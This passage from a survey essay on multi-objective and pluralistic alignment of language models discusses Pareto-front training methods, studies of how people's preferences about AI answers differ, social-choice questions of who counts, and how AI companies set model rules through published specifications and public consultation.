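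Hypervolume depends on the reference point and the scale of each reward, so figures from different papers usually aren't comparable. Hypervolume also doesn't reflect how many people want each trade-off, so a method can gain as much by improving a trade-off that nobody would choose as by improving one that most people want.

### Why training can stop at a dominated point

Training improves a model through many small changes, and this can leave it stuck. Suppose a model can occupy five positions in a row, and each step moves it to a neighbouring one:

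| Position | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

A step from position 2 to position 1 lowers reward 1, and a step to position 3 lowers both rewards. A method that only takes steps that improve both rewards therefore stops at position 2, even though positions 4 and 5 are better on both.

Real training follows slopes instead of steps. A model is at a Pareto stationary point if the slopes of the rewards cancel out under some set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. To a first approximation, no direction then improves every reward at once. When the rewards vary smoothly and the parameters are unrestricted, every Pareto optimal model is stationary, but a stationary model can still be dominated by a distant one, as position 2 is by position 4. Stationarity would be enough if the rewards had no separate peaks, but this isn't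 guaranteed for neural networks.

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) proves that its method, PAMA, converges to a Pareto stationary point. The paper describes this as a point "where no objective can be improved without degrading at least one other", but that is the definition of Pareto optimality. Its formal definition correctly treats stationarity as necessary for optimality, not sufficient.

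PAMA's main advance is speed. Older methods compare the gradients of all the rewards across every parameter, which He and Maghsudi estimate takes about a trillion operations for ten rewards and ten billion parameters. PAMA replaces each reward's gradient with a single number for how much better an answer scored than expected, and counts negative numbers as zero. Because none of these numbers is then negative, the weighted average closest to zero is the smallest of them, and finding it takes about ten operations. The speedup applies only to the step that balances the rewards, but it makes the approach practical for large models.

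He and Maghsudi used PAMA to train models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters to write long, positive film reviews, long, funny answers, and harmless answers that were as long as possible. PAMA's training curves were higher and steadier than those of a fixed weighted sum and an older gradient-based method. These experiments test optimization fairly, but hardly anyone wants answers to be as long as possible.

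Tan and colleagues address the problem of getting stuck more directly. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, reduces the penalty from an objective that a change would hurt if the change would help the others. It multiplies the penalty by 2σ(−S/τ), where S is the others' combined gain and τ controls how quickly the penalty falls as S grows. The full penalty applies when there is no gain, about 54% of it remains at a gain of τ, and about 9% remains at a gain of 3τ. In the five-position example, a similar leniency could let a model pass through a worse stretch on its way to position 4. Their proof still guarantees only a kind of stationary point, where little of this potential gain remains.

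With helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, they had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, grade the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also scored the answers with the reward models:

| Training method | Average grade from DeepSeek | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-Lenient Consensus | 7.49 | 0.89 |
| Better of two models trained on one reward each | 7.13 | 0.44 |
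| GAPO, which seeks changes that help every reward | 7.03 | 0.75 |
| Rewards-in-Context, which puts target scores in the prompt | 6.49 | 0.66 |
| Rewarded soups | 6.18 | 0.29 |

Pareto-Lenient Consensus comes first by both proxy reward and DeepSeek's grades. On BeaverTails, a dataset of safety questions, its hypervolume is also about 32% higher than that of Rewards-in-Context. GAPO and Rewards-in-Context both improve on single-reward training when scored by proxy reward, but neither does when graded by DeepSeek. A front drawn with proxy rewards could therefore show progress that doesn't appear in another judge's grades. Tan and colleagues say the field has no standard way to tell whether training has reached the intended front or merely overfitted the proxies.

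### One model for every weighting

PAMA produces one compromise per training run. Other methods train a single model that accepts any weighting, which is closer to covering the front.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* introduces MAESTRO, which writes the weighting into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, an adversary shifts the weightings towards those on which the model currently performs worst. This resembles maximin training, but it protects neglected weightings rather than people. On BeaverTails, MAESTRO needed 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 18.53 for rewarded soups and 101.94 for eleven separate runs. Its front matched or beat that of the separate runs.

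The researchers also rescored the existing answers for helpfulness and harmlessness with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context, which had done well under the original reward models, scored far worse. This drop suggests that some methods learn the quirks of particular reward models.

The strongest recent results come from LambdaMix, a method Karouzos and Aletras (2026) tested on four current open models in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. LambdaMix gives each reward a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, and mixes the adapters in the proportions the user requests. It trains the adapters together, whereas rewarded soups train their model copies separately and mix them afterwards. At each training step, LambdaMix picks a weighting, mixes the adapters accordingly,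 generates several answers, and uses the same weighting to score them and update the adapters.

On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, LambdaMix had a hypervolume of 0.87 for helpfulness and harmlessness, while the best alternative had 0.78. Moving its dial changed average helpfulness by 1.93 points, compared with 0.30 for the most responsive comparable method. LambdaMix needed one run and 32,000 generated answers, whereas five models with fixed weightings needed five runs and 160,000 answers. On Olmo 3 7B, a method that routes requests among separately trained adapters had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix.

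These figures are averages over many prompts, and a single user may have a different experience. Karouzos and Aletras show what happened when someone asked about manipulation techniques in marketing:

| Weight on helpfulness | What the model did | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Declined and offered ethical strategies | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | Explained scarcity tactics and warned against fake countdown timers | 5.7 | 5.8 |
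| 1 | Explained misleading "original" prices, with an ethical caveat | 8.0 | 7.8 |

The last answer dominates the middle one, so a user who asked for an even balance got a worse answer on both scores than they would have by asking for helpfulness alone. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but a dial can trace a good front on average and still give dominated answers to some questions.

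An adjustable model also lets users turn harmlessness down. Karouzos and Aletras don't treat every point on the front as acceptable either, since they recommend that developers test the settings for harmful output and restrict them where necessary.

### Why nobody knows the true front

Proving that a model is Pareto optimal would require showing that no other setting of its billions of parameters does better on every reward, and nobody can search all those settings. Even a complete search would cover only one architecture, and a better starting model or more data could move the whole front. Rame and colleagues therefore define the front relative to a training procedure and use separate training runs for each weighting of the rewards as their reference.

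Later results show that this reference can be well below the true front. With equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness on Qwen3.5, while the better of the two models trained specifically for equal weights scored 5.04 and 7.75. Rewarded soups had already beaten separate runs in some image experiments. Rame and colleagues also improved their captioning front by mixing in a model trained on both rewards, so the original mixtures had not covered the front.

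In these papers, calling a model "Pareto optimal" therefore usually means that no other model the researchers trained and compared dominates it. This weakens even the most modest claim for Pareto optimality, that no available alternative should dominate the system a developer builds. A developer can discover that a system fails this test by finding one that dominates it, but can't establish that it passes.

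### Checks with people

Researchers know that reward models are a substitute for asking people. *One Model for All* (2026) ranks answers with reward models, as is usual in the field, but concedes that human evaluation "would provide stronger evidence."

Reward models can mislead when they stand in for human judgment. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study image generators, whose reward scores can rise while people find the pictures worse. They tested four reward models against human choices between images and found accuracies from 60% to 88%. Training on the least accurate model raised its own score by 7% but lowered a more accurate model's score by 4%. Their method avoids some of this by giving each prompt its own Pareto front as a target, and it won nearly 80% of comparisons in a human evaluation. This is good evidence of better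 pictures, but it doesn't show whether people with conflicting tastes each got what they wanted.

*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) uses real users' choices between anonymous models' answers to estimate which existing models are undominated, and finds three on the front for code, mathematics and following instructions. Because these objectives are types of task, the front shows what each model is good at but not which users it suits.

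*UC-MOA* (2025) comes closer, because its main evidence is a user study of how well answers match preferences, with front measures as support. Its objectives are still attributes such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. Evidence that a model becomes funnier on request would be useful, but two people could agree that it does and still disagree about whether a joke is offensive.

Some researchers do build rewards for groups of people rather than for attributes. *PAFO* (2026) trains a reward model on everyone's comparisons and then trains a copy further on a minority's comparisons. A developer could use such rewards in any of the methods above. But the results for attributes might not hold for groups, which may be more numerous and conflict more sharply. In Ba and colleagues' experiments, 48% of images beat the baseline on two rewards at once, but only 17% beat it on all four.

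Researchers could test directly whether a front satisfies people who disagree by recruiting such people, generating answers at the setting meant for each group, and asking whether each group prefers the answers from its own setting to those from the others. To test shared behaviour, they would have to show everyone answers from the same setting, including people whose preferences no reward represented in training, and ask whether they could accept them.

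## Studies of human disagreement and of who is left out

To build rewards for people rather than for attributes of text, a developer would need to know how people disagree. Since 2023, researchers have asked tens of thousands of people to rate or compare answers from language models, and have recorded who made each choice. People differ a great deal, but their differences often don't match the groups a developer would sort them into.

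### PRISM

The earlier example about the South African president came from PRISM, the best-known dataset of this kind. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 participants talk to 21 language models in November and December 2023. Each person first filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI, then held up to six conversations, some about anything they liked and others about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the person rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The participants were all English-speaking adults and were disproportionately White, Western and educated.

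In the survey, people largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their own values, rating this 54 on average, with answers spread across the whole scale.

People's backgrounds also affected which models they liked. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. But random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so chance may explain part of these gaps.

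Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people, found the model those people rated highest, and checked how much others liked it. In the US data, panels of 100 white people tended to pick a model that the whole sample liked better on average than the one a representative panel picked. But the white panels' choices left non-white participants worse off, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed.

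Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's first choice when it was shown alongside the others. These models are now out of date, and rankings of current models would differ.

### What people ask for

One PRISM question asked people to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI model should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted all 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, followed by warmth (23%), usefulness (22%) and politeness (22%).

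People who asked for truthfulness often meant different things by it. Some wanted sourced facts that experts agree on. Others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular claims they thought "political correctness" was suppressing. An answer that reports only the expert consensus would satisfy the first wish and frustrate the last. This is a problem for methods that let groups weight truthfulness differently but score it with one shared reward.

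On some subjects, people wanted opposite things. About 15% mentioned whether a model should seem human, and of these 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. About 11% mentioned guardrails, with 65% in favour and 23% against. Many requests were also conditional, for example that a model shouldn't use abusive language unless the user asks for it. A comparison between two answers can't easily record such a condition.

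In these short answers, people wrote what came to mind, so someone who didn't mention politeness may still want it. Two people who coded the same answers also agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

People's choices may also differ from what they ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found errors in nine of the 12 answers that made factual claims. In two cases the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. A reward model that learned from these choices could make a model less truthful, even though truthfulness is what people most often request.

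### Ratings by gender, politics and ethnicity

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Each person rated five answers on all five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. The prompts were all about gender, and the answers came from a small model without safety filters so that some would be objectionable.

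About three people rated each answer, and 85.3% of the time they did not all give the same rating. Even a 4 and a 5 count as disagreement, so this figure doesn't show how far apart the ratings were. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The last three percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they presumably describe odds rather than points on the scale.

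Ali and colleagues then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. Training on women's ratings produced less toxic models than training on men's, by 0.035 on the study's toxicity measure. The researchers' way of handling disagreement mattered more:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
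| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Simpler rating scales also weakened the effect. When the researchers kept every rating but reduced the five-point scale to three points, toxicity fell by 0.225. When the scale had only "agree" and "disagree", it fell by 0.198.

Ali and colleagues conclude that voting discards useful information contained in disagreement. The amount of data may explain part of the difference in results, because keeping only unanimous ratings throws away most of the data. It can't explain all of it, since averaging also leaves one rating per answer and did almost as well as keeping every rating.

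Lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean better representation, though. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged all the answers by a single standard, and the experiment didn't measure whether men and women, or liberals and conservatives, each preferred the results. If men find fewer answers toxic than women do, the largest reduction in toxicity may suit women better than men.

One of the experiments also shows that adding a second reward in training can weaken the effect of the first without reliably improving what the second is meant to improve. Models trained only to reduce toxicity achieved a reduction of 0.243. Those trained for both toxicity and emotional awareness reduced toxicity by only 0.159, and their gain in emotional awareness was not significantly larger.

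### Between groups or within them

The evidence suggests that membership in the groups researchers usually study does not explain most of the disagreement between people, so one reward per group would probably fail to capture most of it.

In the toxicity ratings, agreement within groups was low. Ali and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, and ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants. A single reward for women would thus average over many women who disagree with each other.

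The demographic gaps in what people ask for are also modest. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that men were 12.5 percentage points less likely to request warmth, one of the larger differences. In a population of half men and half women where 23% asked for warmth overall, a gap of that size would account for only about 2% of the variation between people.

A larger study shows that developers may also choose the wrong groups to build rewards for. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to two anonymous models at once, drawn from 28, and picked the better one. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, against 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those over 54. In Britain, it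 came second and tenth in the same age groups. Many models in the middle of the ranking were nearly tied, so a slight difference in taste can shift a model by several places. Still, a developer who built rewards only for each party and ethnic group would have missed age, the largest of the three divides.

People in the same country also differ in their values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between model-generated answers that the researchers had selected to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. In every country, substantial numbers of people leaned each way on both dimensions studied. Some of this spread is probably chance, since each person's score on a dimension averaged only about seven choices. The 21 language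 models tested were far more alike. Their English answers nearly all leaned secular and towards self-expression, a combination that matched only 41% of people's scores.

Dividing people into finer groups would capture more of the variation, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that this soon leaves too little data on each group. A survey with many women may include very few older women of a particular religion. The model may then learn a stereotype of the group from a handful of its members.

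### What leaving out group 3 costs

The running example shows what can happen to a group that the developer misses. The options are still worth (10, 0, 1) for A, (0, 10, 1) for B, (4, 4, 1) for C and (3, 3, 9) for D. A developer who counts only groups 1 and 2 would discard D, because C is better for both. The remaining options are all worth 1 to group 3, so a dial that covers the whole front would give group 3 the same reward at every setting.

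Once group 3 counts, D wins under the sum, the product and maximin, as before. Allowing lotteries changes this somewhat. C is no longer Pareto optimal, because a coin toss between A and B is worth (5, 5, 1). The best lotteries can give A and B equal probability, so if D has probability d, groups 1 and 2 each expect 5 − 2d and group 3 expects 1 + 8d.

The sum is 11 + 4d, which is highest when D is certain. If everyone's disagreement point is zero, the product, (5 − 2d)² × (1 + 8d), is highest when d is 0.75. The minimum is highest when all three groups expect the same amount, which happens when d is 0.4.

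| Rule | Chance of D | Groups 1 and 2 each expect | Group 3 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, with group 3 left out | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Nash product | 0.75 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Maximin | 0.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The first row uses the fair coin toss, which is optimal under every rule when only groups 1 and 2 count. When group 3 is left out, it loses between 3.2 and 8 points, depending on the rule, and the other groups gain between 0.8 and 2 points each. How often D should be chosen depends on the rule, but every rule requires choosing it sometimes, and the developer with two rewards never does.

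### Missing data and averaged data

The simplest reason for group 3 to have no reward is that nobody collected data from it. For example, people who speak no English are absent from PRISM.

People can also take part in a study without being able to express what they want. Zhang and colleagues imagine someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. This person might prefer an answer that mentions their faith, but if every answer is secular, their choice can't reveal this. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Better sampling can therefore recover some missing preferences, provided the developer thinks to look for them.

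Members of group 3 might instead be in the data under another label. Suppose the developer counts them as part of group 1 and averages the rewards of the merged group. If they make up 10% of that group, its average reward is 3.7 for C and 3.6 for D, so C still dominates D. D returns to the Pareto front only if they make up more than a ninth of the merged group. In either case, the developer could truthfully report that every participant had a reward.

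### Rewards built from shared components

Training a separate reward model for each person would avoid averaging, but few people make enough comparisons for that. *LoRe* (2025) needs less data from each person. It learns a few reward functions that everyone shares and a short list of weights on them for each person, so the developer has to learn only the weights for a new user.

These weights can't be negative in *LoRe*, so a component that one person likes can't represent somebody who dislikes it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated people with opposing tastes. With one shared component, non-negative weights predicted 51% of their choices, about as good as guessing. Allowing negative weights raised this to 89%. With a second component, *LoRe* also reached 89% without negative weights.

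Group 3's reward can't be a combination of group 1's and group 2's rewards with non-negative weights, because both groups prefer C to D and any such combination would too. The guarantee for rewarded soups excludes group 3 for the same reason. With a weight of −0.1 on each group's reward, A and B score −1, C scores −0.8 and D scores −0.6, so D comes first, as it should for group 3. But these weights imply that group 3 dislikes whatever the others like, and they can't represent a concern that neither of the other groups' rewards measures. An option worth 9 to every group, for example, would score −1.8 and come last.

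The results on real people are discouraging for individual rewards. Eldagla and colleagues used data from 1,029 people in PRISM and 200 in Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang's team also collected. The Community Alignment participants had made a median of 225 comparisons each. For them, the new method predicted about 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the reward model it started from. All of this gain came from what the population had in common, since removing everybody's personal weights changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

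Earlier results for *LoRe* looked much better because of a formatting error. Its published code put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answers, so the model could identify them without learning anyone's preferences. Fixing the error reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

People may still have stable individual tastes. The method detected strong personal preferences that the researchers had added to the PRISM data, but it could have missed preferences that are weaker or that its features don't capture. The findings do suggest that some of the disagreement within groups is noise, or at least that developers can't tell it from noise with present datasets. A developer may find groups too coarse and individual preferences too hard to predict.

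### A jury from three centuries

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, by Rachel Freedman, replaces the weighted sum of people's rewards with a vote. It first learns personal rewards of the kind just described. For each question, a language model then proposes several answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, the developer asks new people a few questions and adds them to the jury, while the components stay fixed.

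Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The components were six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman chose each century's typical weights by hand. A sixteenth-century traditionalist has an average weight of −1.0 on equality, and a twenty-first-century progressive has +1.2. The experiment allows negative weights because non-negative ones would have made the traditionalist indifferent to equality instead of opposed to it.

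Juries of 30 chose among ten answers to each of three questions, using four voting rules. Plurality counts first choices. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the weakest answer and transfers its votes. Borda gives points for every place in a ranking, and Copeland counts how many rivals an answer beats by majority vote. The numbers in this table identify the answers that won most often:

| Jury | Gender equality | Marriage | Witchcraft |
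|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 20th century | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 21st century | 3 | 9 (Borda: 1) | 9 (Borda, Copeland: 4) |
| Mixed | 6 (Borda, Copeland: 8) | 4 (Borda, Copeland: 6) | 3 |

Changing the jury usually changed the answer. The voting rule mattered less when the jurors all came from the same century. All four rules agreed in seven of those nine cases, compared with one of three with the mixed jury.

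On gender equality and marriage, the mixed jury chose the sixteenth-century jurors' favourite answer under plurality and instant-runoff voting, and the twentieth-century jurors' favourite under Borda and Copeland. The twenty-first-century jurors' favourite never won, although they made up a third of the jury. The sixteenth-century jurors' favourite probably won under plurality and instant-runoff because they agreed with each other far more than the others did, so they didn't split their first-choice votes. Borda and Copeland also count lower preferences, which seems to have helped the twentieth-century jurors' answers. The jurors are invented, so the experiment can't show what real juries would choose, but it does show that equal representation on a jury doesn't guarantee equal influence.

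Freedman wants to update the jury to avoid locking in old values. In her thought experiment, the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth AI workshop succeed in building AI and align it to the values of their time. If society then relied on that AI as widely as people rely on language models today, it would hold back later moral change.

She proves that if values shift by at most δ in each period and the jury includes people from the last ω periods, outdated jurors add an error of at most (ω − 1)δ/2. With a five-period window and shifts of at most 0.1 per period, the limit is 0.2. Errors in estimating jurors' weights and in sampling the population add to this. A shorter window keeps the jury more current but makes it smaller.

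However, the proof measures people's values only as weights on the old components. A system with components from 1956 could track changing views about authority but might be unable to represent a later concern about online privacy. Keeping the components fixed makes updating easy, but it can also leave new kinds of concern unrecorded.

### Standing

All these methods start with people who give feedback, which leaves out many of those an AI system affects. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, separates three decisions designers must make: whose values count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. He calls the first "standing", after the legal right to bring a case.

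His example is a self-driving car that learns to drive from its passengers. They may want it to go fast, while everyone else would benefit from lower energy use. Baum cites a study that found a car's programming can change its energy use per mile by 13%, which is a lot across a worldwide fleet. Even a car that served every passenger perfectly could leave out the interests of other people who breathe the air.

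Non-users can answer a survey, but some other stakeholders can't. Very young children can't compare two chatbot answers, and about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Parents care about their children and may speak for them reasonably well. People who haven't been born have no such obvious representative, and they may eventually far outnumber the people alive now. Animals are affected too, for instance when robots manage livestock. A robot that learned only from farm managers might treat the animals worse than a human farmhand would.

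Baum suggests that somebody could act as a proxy for those who can't take part, but the result depends heavily on how the proxy works. For example, 41 studies of how much people discount the future found annual rates from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a benefit next year counts for more than the same benefit now, and at an infinite rate the later benefit counts for nothing. A developer who used such studies to speak for future people could get almost any answer. For animals such as cows, people can observe behaviour or scan brains, but they still have to guess what the results mean.

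Developers also can't leave standing to the system, because any procedure for deciding who counts must start with some people's views. For example, women in the United States gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum thinks this weakens the case for basing AI ethics on society's aggregate views, since designers must make controversial moral choices before they can aggregate those views. But designers who choose the system's ethics themselves face the same questions, so the problem is no reason to stop asking people for their views.

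### Adding another reward

A defender of the Pareto approach can reply that the developer can always add a reward for anyone who is missing. This reply works completely for group 3, and it also works for pedestrians or neighbours whom a developer could survey but hasn't. It is a good reason to keep a reward set open to additions after a system is in use.

Adding a reward for a missing group works less well when the developer doesn't know who is missing. The developer can't learn this from the reward set, because training can succeed on every reward in it while group 3 gets almost nothing. Somebody has to notice the group, and groups that match no familiar demographic label are easy to miss. The developer also needs answers that let the group's members express what they want, and enough comparisons to learn a reward that predicts their choices. For children, future people and animals, the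 new reward would mostly reflect the judgment of whoever wrote it.

Each new reward also tends to enlarge the front, so the developer relies more on some other rule to choose among the options. That rule's result may depend on how many rewards there are. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) warns that people could manipulate society's aggregate values to bias AI systems. Adding rewards is one way this could happen. Suppose group 1 persuades the developer that it is really two groups with identical preferences. The Pareto front stays the same, because the duplicate reward always equals the original. But the sum for A rises from 11 to 21 and the sum for D only from 15 to 18, so a developer who adds up the rewards now picks A. Group 3 still has a reward of its own, but the value of that reward falls from 9 to 1.

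## How deployed systems settle the trade-off

The companies behind widely used AI assistants settle most trade-offs by writing rules for their models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published its rules since 2024 in a document called the Model Spec. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and Microsoft released a draft code of conduct in September 2026. All three have asked the public for comments, but each company still makes the final decision.

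### Who can change what in ChatGPT

The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced five values to organise its rules: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Few people would object to any of these, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that they often conflict.

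OpenAI resolves most conflicts by ranking the sources of instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls this the chain of command. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the levels in order, and Mowshowitz finds that order essentially unchanged in the October version. A "developer" is a business that builds a product on the model.

| Level | What it contains | Who can change it |
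|---|---|---|
| Root and system | Hard rules, such as refusing to help make a bomb | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | A business's instructions for its own product | The business, within the hard rules |
| User | The user's instructions, and defaults such as objectivity | The business or the user, by explicit request |
| Guideline | Weak defaults, such as tone | The business or the user, even by implication |

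This resembles lexicographic priority, except that it ranks sources of instructions instead of objectives. If a shop tells its assistant to discuss only the shop's products, a customer will usually not get a comparison with a rival's products, however useful it would be. The customer's point on the Pareto front must therefore lie within the range the business allows.

People who are affected by an answer but give no instructions have no level in this table. Their interests count only if OpenAI writes a rule that protects them, or if a business or user happens to care about them.

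Some rules require the model to balance considerations. For example, an AI agent should avoid irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises while finishing its task quickly and well. In October 2026 OpenAI moved its rule about controlling side effects from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. It seems odd to let users accept side effects on other people's behalf, such as the deletion of a colleague's files, but the hard rules still protect the colleague from the most serious harms.

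OpenAI's staff decide what goes into the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and a group that OpenAI calls "cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. They come from departments such as research, product and legal, whereas "stakeholders" usually means everyone a system affects. OpenAI also weighs its own interests. One of its three stated goals is to keep its "license to operate", which OpenAI (2025) explained in an earlier version of the Spec as protecting the company from legal and reputational harm.

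OpenAI defends ranking instructions on grounds of freedom, arguing that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought were good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everybody. The chain of command leaves many choices to users, but OpenAI still has to judge which ones to leave open. It acknowledges that intelligence alone can't determine what counts as "helpful and safe" because the answer depends on values.

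The published rules also describe behaviour that OpenAI is aiming for and usually expects to reach within about three months. Its models do not yet fully follow them.

### Other companies' rules

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution has a similar structure. A few hard constraints always apply. Businesses can adjust many of Claude's defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them further within the business's limits. Mowshowitz sees a difference in emphasis, with OpenAI mostly writing principles for action and Anthropic trying to describe a good character. But someone who wants a different trade-off has much the same options in practice under both.

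Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft's draft code focuses on keeping humans in control of very capable AI. The company intends to use the code to guide its models from 2027, so the code does not explain how Microsoft's present systems behave.

### No published front over groups

No developer of a widely used assistant is known to train or offer a Pareto front over groups of people. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale wrote in 2026 that methods from social choice theory and pluralistic alignment "have not yet been applied to broadly available models". Companies reveal little about how they train their models, and OpenAI deliberately leaves its training recipes out of the Model Spec. A company could therefore be using such methods privately, but its users couldn't choose from a Pareto front they aren't shown.

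The closest equivalent in ChatGPT is probably the setting for how long the model thinks before it answers. Longer thinking tends to improve answers to hard questions but takes more time. OpenAI introduced the setting in September 2025 so that users could choose their own balance. In January 2026 it lowered the standard thinking time because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It also lowered the "extended" setting by mistake and didn't restore it until 4 February, so for more than three weeks users who had chosen extended thinking got less of it.

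Users can also choose a base style and adjust the model's warmth and emoji use. These settings control attributes of text, which most of the rewards in the training experiments also measure.

OpenAI strikes a different balance between freedom and safety for one group, users aged 13 to 17. Under separate principles introduced in December 2025, the model refuses violent or sexualized role-play with them and encourages those in danger to involve a trusted adult. Adults chose this balance for them. A reward fitted to teenagers' own comparisons might well favour fewer restrictions, which is a good reason not to let that reward determine the balance.

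### Asking the public

The best-known attempt to let the public write an AI system's rules is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023 and described in a 2024 paper. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals.

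The voting software divided people into two groups with different patterns of opinion. To favour statements that did well in both groups, the organisers scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement that 70% of each group supports scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. One with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.475, although its average support is higher. This score is close to Nash's product, with shares of agreement in place of gains.

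About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. A research model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models. Staff decided which statements to merge or leave out, and what to carry over into the product.

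The method finds common ground, so it helps little where people are firmly divided. For example, participants split over whether an AI system should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the organisers left that statement out. A company still has to decide what its model does when the two conflict. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also point out that the exercise included only US citizens, while people all over the world use the models.

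OpenAI has run similar exercises. Before it revised the Model Spec in February 2025, about 1,000 people took part in pilot studies on model behaviour and on proposed rules, according to the news report *OpenAI revises Model Spec for enhanced AI behavior*. Later that year, it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, who ranked several answers to questions on which people's values differ. OpenAI compared their rankings with the ones its rules implied. The rankings usually agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI drafted possible changes to the rules, and its staff decided which to adopt.

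OpenAI credits this process with several improvements to the September 2025 version, including to the sections on safety limits and seeking the truth. How far these rule changes affected the answers people received would depend on later training, and OpenAI has not published a before-and-after comparison like the one for Anthropic's research model.

A well-chosen sample of 1,000 people is large enough to estimate what a population thinks on average, but it would include only about ten people from a group that makes up 1% of the population.

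The newest exercises are more open, since anyone can respond. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI is asking the public where people disagree with the new balance. Microsoft is holding a public consultation on its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. However, the people who respond are likely to be those who already follow AI policy. Neither company has published the number of participants or a list of the changes made in response.

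### When personal settings are enough

Companies might not need to find out what the public wants if everyone could choose their own point on the Pareto front. This works well for writing style. One person can have short, blunt answers and another can have long, friendly ones, and neither has any reason to care about the other's setting.

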